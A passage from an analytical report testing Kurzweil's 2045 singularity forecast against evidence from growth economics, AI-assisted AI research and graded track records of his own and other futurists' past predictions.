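| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
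| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Total capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Rising, but over a century from dominance | Passed |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No broad surge in industries that use information technology | Failed |

His date of about 2100 comes from the third row. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. The share was roughly 40 percent around 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would take about 85 years to reach 80 percent. He gives a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which past years he uses to estimate the trend. Even this sign may overstate progress towards a singularity, since he suspects that housing and measurement errors explain part of the rise.

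According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the published version has a slightly different list that includes a rapid fall in the price of capital goods and faster wage growth, neither of which had appeared. The same two signs passed, again with a wait of about a century.

Newer figures give a similar result. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of income in non-farm business at about 57 percent in 2016 and 54 percent in 2025, so capital's share rose by about a third of a point a year, a little slower than Nordhaus's trend. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent in about 2130. To reach 80 percent by 2045, it would have to rise five times as fast. American output per hour has grown faster lately, by 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, but it grew about that fast around 2000.

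The economist Robin Hanson commented on an early version in *Failed Singularity Model*, noting that four of the six predictions had failed and that the best estimates put the elasticity below one. But he called this "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. Nordhaus's data are strong evidence against a gradual takeover by cheap machines that is already well under way. They are much weaker evidence about machines that can do every human job, because his elasticity estimate uses data from decades when machines couldn't do that. The elasticity would jump if a machine could replace a worker completely.

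The Australian economist John Quiggin raises a similar problem about spending. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, October 2026) reposts his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, November 2026) applies the argument to today's AI boom. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it. If its price halves and they buy twice as much, they spend the same amount. Quiggin says this is roughly what has happened for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed about constant.

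For example, if computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and its price-performance improves by 50 percent a year, it adds about two percentage points to yearly growth. That contribution is large but the same every year, so growth speeds up only if computing's share of the economy rises. Nordhaus looked for such a shift among 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight shift in the opposite direction, which slows growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

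Quiggin thinks superintelligent agents might make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI might instead transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He finds the second possibility "a bit more plausible" at present but says nobody can be sure. His measure, the share of spending that goes to computing, is useful because it would respond sooner than total growth, since it has to rise well before computing can dominate the economy. It could also rise in an investment bubble, so a rise would be weaker evidence than a long failure to rise.

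### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI starts to improve itself, the laboratories building it should notice first, because a change that begins inside a few companies is slow to appear in national accounts.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. It also said that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although it used its own models to rate the work. These statements are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another, the pace would rise by only 35 percent. AI would have to do half of the work instantly for the pace to double.

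METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data, and the economist Noah Smith quotes its report in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 review of the debate. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. The 80 percent applies only to the extra speed, so if the pace had risen by half, AI would account for an increase of 40 percent. Smith points out that METR used data that outsiders can't see and Anthropic's private index of ability, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the guess.

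People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

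Evidence of a speed-up isn't yet evidence of an explosion, because each advance has two opposing effects. It improves the AI that does the research, but it also uses up an easy idea, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose better methods double the efficiency of AI training every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. If the gain in research ability is slightly stronger, so that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the doublings take 8 months, 7.2, 6.5 and so on. The infinite series adds up to 8/(1 − 0.9), or 80 months, which is hyperbolic growth again. If the loss of easy ideas is slightly stronger, so that each doubling takes 10 percent more time, the doublings take 8 months, 8.8, 9.7 and so on, and no explosion ever comes.

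The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. Five doublings take 33 months in the first case and 49 in the second. Three or four years of good data could separate them, but Ho and colleagues' estimate of eight months per doubling had a range of about five to fourteen.

Critics think the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the speedup from AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest essay on Smith's blog, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that further progress needs exponentially more money and computing, and that AI progress hasn't sped up, though METR's later finding casts some doubt on that last claim. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

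*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from getting four-digit sums wrong in 2023 to tackling a famous unsolved problem in 2026. If he is right, measurements of how much AI helps today could understate how much it will help soon. However, an AI researcher may need weeks of expensive computing to learn whether an idea works, whereas mathematicians can check a proof quickly.

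Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence. If AI greatly sped up AI research, that would support Kurzweil's claim that progress feeds on itself, but it wouldn't test his predictions about brains and implants.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect such an explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

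He shows how fast that growth would have to be with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such claims are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
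- One slow step can hold up a whole process.
- Physical limits eventually slow any improvement in hardware.
- Huge gains in computing have brought much smaller gains in intelligence.

His best data concern the second reason. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort about eighteenfold.

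Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that an eighteenfold increase is small when spread over all that progress. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in those years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If every doubling of AI's ability made AI researchers more than 14 percent more productive, and ideas ran out no faster than they did for chips, progress would still speed up. Diminishing returns alone don't settle the question. Thorstad's fifth reason may be more important, because the reply assumes that improvements in chips or software turn into better research at a reasonable rate, and nobody has a trustworthy measure of that.

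His first reason depends on what you count as ordinary. Growth of 20 percent a year would be unprecedented in a country at the technological frontier, but growth of 2 percent would also have been unprecedented before the Industrial Revolution. Thorstad uses von Foerster's formula as a warning that rapid growth often slows. Alexander interprets the same history differently: growth slowed because people had fewer children, a limit that doesn't apply to software. Both are right about population, but they disagree about whether something else would slow AI. The likely candidates are electricity, chips and money.

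Thorstad could be entirely correct without refuting Kurzweil, because they are discussing different kinds of growth, and Kurzweil's doesn't have to reach infinity. The mildest version of his 2045 condition, a thousandfold increase in intelligence, requires ten doublings, or one every 1.9 years from 2026 at a constant pace. The millionfold version requires one about every eleven months, which is fast but still only exponential. If nothing accelerated between now and 2045, that would count against his law of accelerating returns but not necessarily against his date.

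### Whether a sudden take-off could escape every test

All these tests look for gradual acceleration, so a defender of 2045 could say that the change will come late and all at once. Hanson provides the best argument for taking this seriously. In *How Far Will We Fall?*, posted in November 2026, he divides history into periods of steady exponential growth:

| Period | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
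| Genomes | Size of genomes | 400 million years |
| Brains | Size of brains | 35 million years |
| Foraging | Human economy and numbers | 250,000 years |
| Farming | Human economy | 1,000 years |
| Industry | Human economy | 20 years |

Growth was steady within each period, then sped up by a factor of between 11 and 250 in less time than one doubling had previously taken. An economist looking for a rising growth rate in Roman times, or during most of the next fifteen centuries, would have found none. If the pattern holds, the next transition should take less than 20 years, so it could begin in the late 2020s, or even in 2040, and be over by 2045 without any of Nordhaus's signs appearing first.

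Hanson's pattern only weakly supports 2045. He expects the next period "roughly sometime in the next century". The earlier periods lasted between 8 and about 14 doublings and the industrial period has had 7, so on his figures the next transition is due in about 20 to 150 years. Four transitions are very few to generalise from, and the choice of events is open to the same doubts as in the milestone chart. Hanson now thinks falling birth rates and heavy regulation of AI will probably prevent the next transition.

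Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and nanobots in the brain during the 2030s, and both should be visible long before 2045. If neither had appeared by 2040, a late take-off could still make the 2045 date right, but anyone defending it would need reasons other than Kurzweil's, because he doesn't predict fifteen quiet years followed by a jump.

Sudden progress is also much easier in software than in surgery. An AI system could improve greatly in a month, and there would be no earlier sign of it in economic statistics. But a brain implant with a ten-year safety record in 2045 must be implanted in its first patients by 2035.

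## How Kurzweil's past predictions were scored

Kurzweil calculated that 86 percent of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had come true. People who trust his dates often cite this figure as the share of his predictions that have come true. When volunteers graded the book's predictions for 2009, one group found 42 percent of them at least weakly true and another found 30 percent.

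### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the book's account of 2009 into 147 predictions. He judged 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86 percent figure combines the first two groups. He considered only the first group, 78 percent, to have fully come true by the end of 2009.

This was his second count that year. Early in 2010 he had told the blogger Michael Anissimov that the book made 108 predictions for 2009, and that 102 of them, or 94 percent, were correct or essentially correct. John Rennie reports this in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The later list has 39 more items, and the number that Kurzweil called partially correct rose from 3 to 17, so his score for the same book fell by eight percentage points.

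Kurzweil used "essentially correct" to mean that a prediction would come true within the next few years. He argued that the book's predictions were for decades, not single years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He gave his bet with Mitchell Kapor as an example. If a computer failed the Turing test in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win, but Kurzweil would still regard his vision of the future as essentially correct.

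This is a fair answer to someone who thinks no machine will ever pass, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know when one will. Kurzweil took up forecasting to work out timing. His rule also gives the 2029 forecast at least four years of leeway.

A forecast that is only a few years early can also be far off in the quantity it predicts. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2009. IBM's Roadrunner, the machine he cited, ran at just over one petaflop, about a twentieth of the predicted speed. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it essentially correct because IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012. Both were describing the same error, which was large in speed but amounted to a delay of three to four years.

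Kurzweil was also sometimes lenient in marking his predictions correct. He marked as correct a prediction that spare computers linked over the internet would match the capacity of the brain. His main example was Folding@home, a volunteer network that by his figures ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of his target. He did the same for a prediction that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, though he conceded that most American carriers didn't yet offer video calls on mobile phones. Part of his evidence was Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010.

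### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted judges other than Kurzweil. He first graded ten of the predictions, chosen at random, and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he couldn't classify. He then recruited volunteers and published their results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Volunteers rated each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide. Nine volunteers worked directly for Armstrong, and one of them judged all 172 statements. Giving each of the nine equal weight made little difference to the results. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia where volunteers earned points, rated the predictions more harshly.

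In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. He gave each volunteer the statements in random order and asked them to ignore the pandemic. Thirty-four volunteers returned 3,078 verdicts, and 24 of them judged every statement. About 12 percent of the verdicts were "true", about 12 percent "weakly true", about 15 percent "weakly false", and just over half "false".

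| Who judged | Year forecast | Statements | Right | Wrong | Partial or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% | About 66% | About 10% |

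"Right" includes essentially correct and weakly true, and "wrong" includes weakly false and the two predictions that Kurzweil first described as ten years off.

The 86 percent figure covers only one book's predictions for one year, and leaves out the forecasts for 2019, on which Kurzweil did much worse. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later presented it as Kurzweil's score on all his predictions since the 1990s, in a passage quoted by the blogger Dan Luu.

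The judges of the 2019 predictions agreed moderately well. Armstrong numbered the ratings from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly over the five ratings, and 2 if half the judges said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. The judges disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

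They were unanimous about five statements, all about virtual reality or remote presence, and judged all five false. In two of them, Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and distant people to appear so real that you could think they were in the room. In the other three, he had expected artificial touch to be widely available and fully convincing, popular for medical examinations and sex, and often preferred even when a human partner was nearby.

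The judges gave their highest accuracy rating to Kurzweil's prediction that a human underclass would still exist. Their second-highest rating went to a more impressive prediction, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption but databases would still record almost everything they did.

### Three predictions under different readings

Kurzweil predicted that telephone communication would be "primarily wireless" by 2009. This was clearly correct, since 67 percent of the world's people used mobile phones that year and 18 percent used fixed lines, according to International Telecommunication Union estimates he cites. A strict grader could object that only a quarter of American homes relied entirely on mobiles, or could ask for minutes of conversation instead of numbers of users. The forecast wasn't especially daring, since mobile users had overtaken fixed ones worldwide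 by 2002.

He also predicted that people would create most text by speaking. They didn't, and the word "most" makes the error hard to dispute. The book makes the claim twice, once about computers and once about education, so Kurzweil graded it twice. He marked the education version wrong but the computer version partially correct, because dictation apps had just become popular on phones. The computer version also said that keyboards would remain in use, which might earn it some credit. In 2010 he thought it plausible that people would create most text by speaking within ten years, but they were still typing in 2020.

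The third prediction was that people would "typically" have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. Kurzweil marked it essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a computer and a printer. He reasoned that each device contained at least one computer, so the total was close to a dozen, and that chips with several cores would soon raise it. Rennie asked how many people really carried a dozen computers, and how many of those computers were networked, apart from a phone and its wireless earpiece.

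If each device counts as one computer, Kurzweil's imaginary worker had about six, and the prediction failed. If every processor counts, the prediction may have succeeded, but it would have been much less ambitious, because a desk in 1999 with a computer, a printer and a mobile phone already held several processors. The verdict also depends on "typically". One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* would call something common if seeing it isn't surprising, and typical only if its absence is surprising. The reader complained that Kurzweil says "typical" when he means common, and "common" when he means that something is on sale.

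### Loopholes and replies

Rennie's wider complaint in IEEE Spectrum was that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". He quoted a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be embedded in clothing and the environment. Taken literally, this was wrong. If Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, he was right but predicted very little, because this was already happening. The BlackBerry and Treo smartphones came out in 2002.

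Rennie also objected that Kurzweil switches between literal and generous readings of his predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that people would use eyeglasses that project images into the eye, and he reasonably defended this by pointing out that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. But he also marked correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", while citing a forecast that one important type would have only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie used a similar forecast as evidence that such chips were a niche product. Kurzweil's better argument was that most image sensors were already built in layers.

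Critics can distort a prediction too. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) discuss how to turn a loose statement into one that evidence could contradict. They warn against the debating trick of stretching an opponent's claims while narrowing your own, and recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version.

Kurzweil's strongest reply to his critics is that they judged him on a selection of his predictions. A Newsweek sidebar listed three of his predictions for 2009 as accurate and a larger number as false. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek* quotes him as saying that some of the "false" ones were true and others only a few years away. Anissimov had listed seven apparent failures. Neither list could show how often Kurzweil was right, because seven failures among 147 predictions would still leave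 him 95 percent correct.

In 2012 Alex Knapp wrote in Forbes that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil called this "itself blatantly inaccurate" and again cited his review of all 147, according to 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). This reply doesn't work against Armstrong's assessment, because his volunteers graded a full list of statements instead of failures selected by a critic.

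### Why the totals differ

Forgiving late predictions explains only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores. Without the 12 late predictions he called essentially correct, his score falls from 86 to 78 percent. The difference in the number of statements doesn't explain much more. Armstrong counted 25 more statements than Kurzweil, and if all 25 were false, Kurzweil's 115 correct predictions would still give a score of 67 percent, 25 points above the score from Armstrong's first group. This calculation is rough because the two men divided the text in different places, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from how the judges interpreted the words and what they believed about the world in 2009.

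Splitting a passage into parts can still decide its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so the passage scored 50 percent even though its only ambitious claim failed. Another reader applied a stricter standard to the ten predictions that Armstrong had graded himself, requiring every part of a prediction to be right, and passed only two of them.

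Another reader pointed out that a forecaster could inflate a score by counting each consequence of a true claim as a separate success, but counting a false claim and all its consequences as a single failure. Suppose a book contains ten groups of four statements, and five of the groups come true. The score is 50 percent if every statement is counted, but 80 percent (20 out of 25) if each failed group counts as one failure. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil did this throughout his review, but he did use one product, a phone-based reader for blind people made by his own company, to support five separate "correct" verdicts.

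The choice of judges also matters, since Armstrong's two groups rated the same statements and differed by 12 points. Kurzweil knows more about new products than most volunteers. The strict reader nearly marked one of the ten predictions false before learning that the systems it described existed. But Kurzweil may also think new technologies are more widespread than they are, and he has an interest in the result. A commenter suggested showing the judges Kurzweil's evidence to see how many changed their minds. That would help separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about what the predictions mean, but nobody seems to have tried it.

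Armstrong and his co-authors called the predictions for 2009 "surprisingly good" but Kurzweil's assessment of them "very inaccurate", which they thought cast some doubt on his later forecasts. These judgements are compatible, because a forecaster may do well to get 42 percent of his ten-year predictions right and still be too confident about the next set if he believes he got 86 percent right.

### Right but early

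Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he foresees the right technologies but expects them too soon. Several of his misses fit this description. In 2010 he admitted that synthetic voices didn't yet sound fully human in long passages, but today's often do. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that many of his software predictions for 2019, including real-time captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years.

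The same reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. Kurzweil expected computers to use carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they still use silicon. He also expected tiny ultrasonic devices to be replacing ordinary loudspeakers by 2009, which hasn't happened. These technologies may still arrive, but engineers have met the same needs in other ways, so there is little reason to call the predictions early.

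Readers of Armstrong's second study suggested two versions of the defence: events might arrive ten years later than Kurzweil expects, or they might take twice as long. Both versions imply that his ten-year predictions for 2009 should have been mostly true by 2019. They differ on his predictions for 2019, which should be mostly true in 2029 under the first version but not until 2039 under the second, so we can use those to test which version is right. No panel appears to have regraded the 2019 predictions since 2020.

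Either version of this defence would also move Kurzweil's main dates. A ten-year delay would put human-level AI in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long, the 2029 date he gave in 1999 becomes 2059, and the 2045 date he gave in 2005 becomes 2085. Anyone who defends his record this way is therefore giving up the timeline. Without a stated delay, the defence is too easy to satisfy, because most of his predictions describe things that stay true once they happen, so his score will rise as long as technology keeps improving, however slowly.

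Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people in different places would routinely hold meetings of all kinds, and he marked this correct, citing services such as Skype. He also predicted that in 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. This was false in 2019 but became true for many people in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices and schools.

The technology for meeting remotely had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person, and most pupils went back to their classrooms when schools reopened. Kurzweil correctly predicted what computers would make possible but misjudged what people would choose, which his law of accelerating returns cannot forecast.

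## What a track record can show about a long-range forecast

Armstrong's volunteers scored the same predictions very differently than Kurzweil did. The value of such scores as evidence about Kurzweil's 2045 forecast depends on how people scored the predictions, how well other long-range forecasters have done, and whether success with one kind of forecast carries over to another.

### Rules for keeping score

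Kurzweil and his judges could have avoided most of their disputes by following six rules:

- Write the resolution criteria in advance, so that nobody has to decide afterwards what "typically" meant.
- Use judges who gain nothing from the result.
- Give every prediction a probability.
- Compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "nothing changes".
- Give more credit for predictions that were harder to make.
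- Count every prediction, including the forgotten ones.

The difficulty of the forecasts matters because a cautious person can build a perfect record. By his own count, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets by 2022, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. His record is a good reason to doubt a claim he bets against, but he could have built it without foreseeing any big change.

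Once forecasters give probabilities, anyone can calculate their Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. A skill score compares B with the baseline's score, B₀:

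skill = 1 − B/B₀

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one no better than the baseline, and a negative score means one worse than the baseline. Suppose three people forecast whether each of ten new products will be in common use in ten years, and four of the products are in common use by then.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against "always 50 percent" | Skill against "nothing changes" |
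|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent for every product | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 40 percent for every product | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 70 percent for five products, of which three succeed, and 20 percent for the rest, of which one succeeds | 0.205 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Suppose 40 percent of a set of new products catch on. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives every product an 80 percent chance does exactly as well as one who says that none will catch on. A forecaster who gives every product a 40 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which ones will succeed and barely beats a coin flip. Only a forecaster who gives higher chances to the products that do catch on knows something about the particular products. The choice of baseline also changes how good every forecaster looks, so forecasters should name it before the results come in.

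### Many predictions, little evidence

A hundred predictions are much less evidence than they seem if they tend to succeed or fail together. The five statements about 2019 that every volunteer judged false all assumed that virtual contact would become convincing, so one mistake accounts for all five failures.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent predictions that would be equally informative. For n predictions whose results have an average correlation of r, it is

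n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With an r of 0.2, the 105 statements about 2019 are equivalent to 105/21.8, or about five, independent predictions. More predictions of the same sort would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/r, so even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than five. Nobody has measured r for Kurzweil's predictions, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The 105 statements would be equivalent to about 17 independent predictions with an r of 0.05, and about two with an r of 0.5.

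The correlation reduces how much we can infer about his next set of predictions, though it doesn't change his score for 2019. If the 105 statements were independent, that score of about 24 percent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With the equivalent of only five independent predictions, the standard error is about 19 points, and a high score would have been just as uncertain.

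The problem is worse for long-range forecasts because independent ones take so long to collect. *On Futurism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises the idea of listening to eighty-year-olds who have done well over three rounds of twenty-year forecasts, but predicts that most people would ignore them if they disagreed with current fashion. A reader replied that forecasters could start a new twenty-year round every five or ten years instead of waiting for the last one to end. This would produce more forecasts, but two rounds that begin five years apart share fifteen years of history, so one unexpected event could make the forecasts in both wrong.

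### AI timelines since the 1950s

Pooling many people's forecasts avoids waiting for any one forecast to come due. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, 62 by experts and 33 by others, such as journalists and amateurs. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

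Many of the experts' dates for human-level AI were fifty years apart. Yet 21 of the 62 experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 percent) predicted it would arrive between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the subject seem urgent, but the forecaster won't have to face a failed prediction until late in his career.

Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts' dates differed from anyone else's, but with so few forecasts they could easily have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points in the size of the cluster. They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. That resemblance is limited evidence against the forecasts, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range predictions. The disagreement among experts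 is stronger evidence, because if their dates are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong.

Kurzweil's forecasts fall outside the cluster of predictions about twenty years out. He named 2029 thirty years ahead and 2045 forty years ahead, and he has kept both dates. His forecasts can therefore be checked when those years arrive, unlike a forecast of "in twenty years" that someone has repeated since 1980.

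Forecasters may choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and noticed that the dates fell around their seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict version, in which AI arrives just as the forecaster is due to die. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. They rejected the law, but their test doesn't rule out a weaker preference for any date within the forecaster's lifetime, such as one twenty years before death.

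Kurzweil was 51 when he published the 2029 date for human-level AI, and an average American man that age could expect to live about 26 more years, until around 2025. The date is therefore close to the end of his expected lifespan. His date for the singularity is about twenty years past the end of that lifespan, though he expects medicine to keep him alive to see it. Even if hope influenced him, the records of computing prices would be no better or worse as evidence. His motives matter most where we have to take his word for something, as with the timing of nanobots.

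### Grading the futurists

In 2022 the blogger Dan Luu graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he used to avoid choosing people for their successes. He read predictions literally and counted near misses as misses. Among those who had made enough checkable predictions, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Kurzweil 7 percent (4 of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Kurzweil's successes tended to be safe predictions, such as his prediction that the economy wouldn't collapse.

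Luu found much better forecasters among people who knew one industry thoroughly. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50 percent on nine predictions, most of them about the next five to ten years. Luu concluded that detailed knowledge works better than applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. That is plausible, but Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right. Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, points out that Luu also treats the futurists' failures as evidence against today's attempts to forecast the far future.

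Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives a more favourable assessment. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for being right. Arb searched 475 of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, for predictions about technology. The table covers those made at least 30 years ahead.

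| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, counting them as misses | Right among the difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

The last column leaves out ambiguous cases and covers predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty, meaning they went beyond the trends of the time. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

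Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He thought forecasts from people making a serious effort should do better than these casual ones. He admits there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" record. Getting half the predictions right would be poor if each had an even chance of coming true, but excellent if each had a one-in-ten chance. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but the scorers assigned them decades after the predictions were made, knowing what had happened.

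Luu disputed some of the verdicts as well. Arb had marked a statement that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right, though such a statement can hardly be wrong. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model repeat the work on a newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb both found ten of the same predictions, and they gave the same score to seven of them. When the model read the article several times, the number of predictions it found varied from 12 to 17.

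Professional futurists have had similar hit rates. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines a famous 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Judges had found about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 percent confident in their forecasts, and so called the book grossly overconfident. At 90 percent confidence, the forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. Karnofsky replies, correctly, that people can be bad at stating their confidence and still have interesting ideas about the future, but someone planning around a date needs to know how confident to be.

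*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that we can learn little from past forecasts of ten years or more about how accurate such forecasts tend to be. Forecasters often worded them too vaguely to judge, rarely stated their confidence, and had little incentive to be accurate. Most of the forecasts also can't be compared with a baseline. This doesn't show that long-range forecasting is impossible, but it leaves both Karnofsky's optimism and Luu's pessimism without firm support.

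### Experts after 25 years

A better test requires collecting precise probabilities and then waiting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on an easier task. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the probability of certain rare changes, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or its borders moving, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

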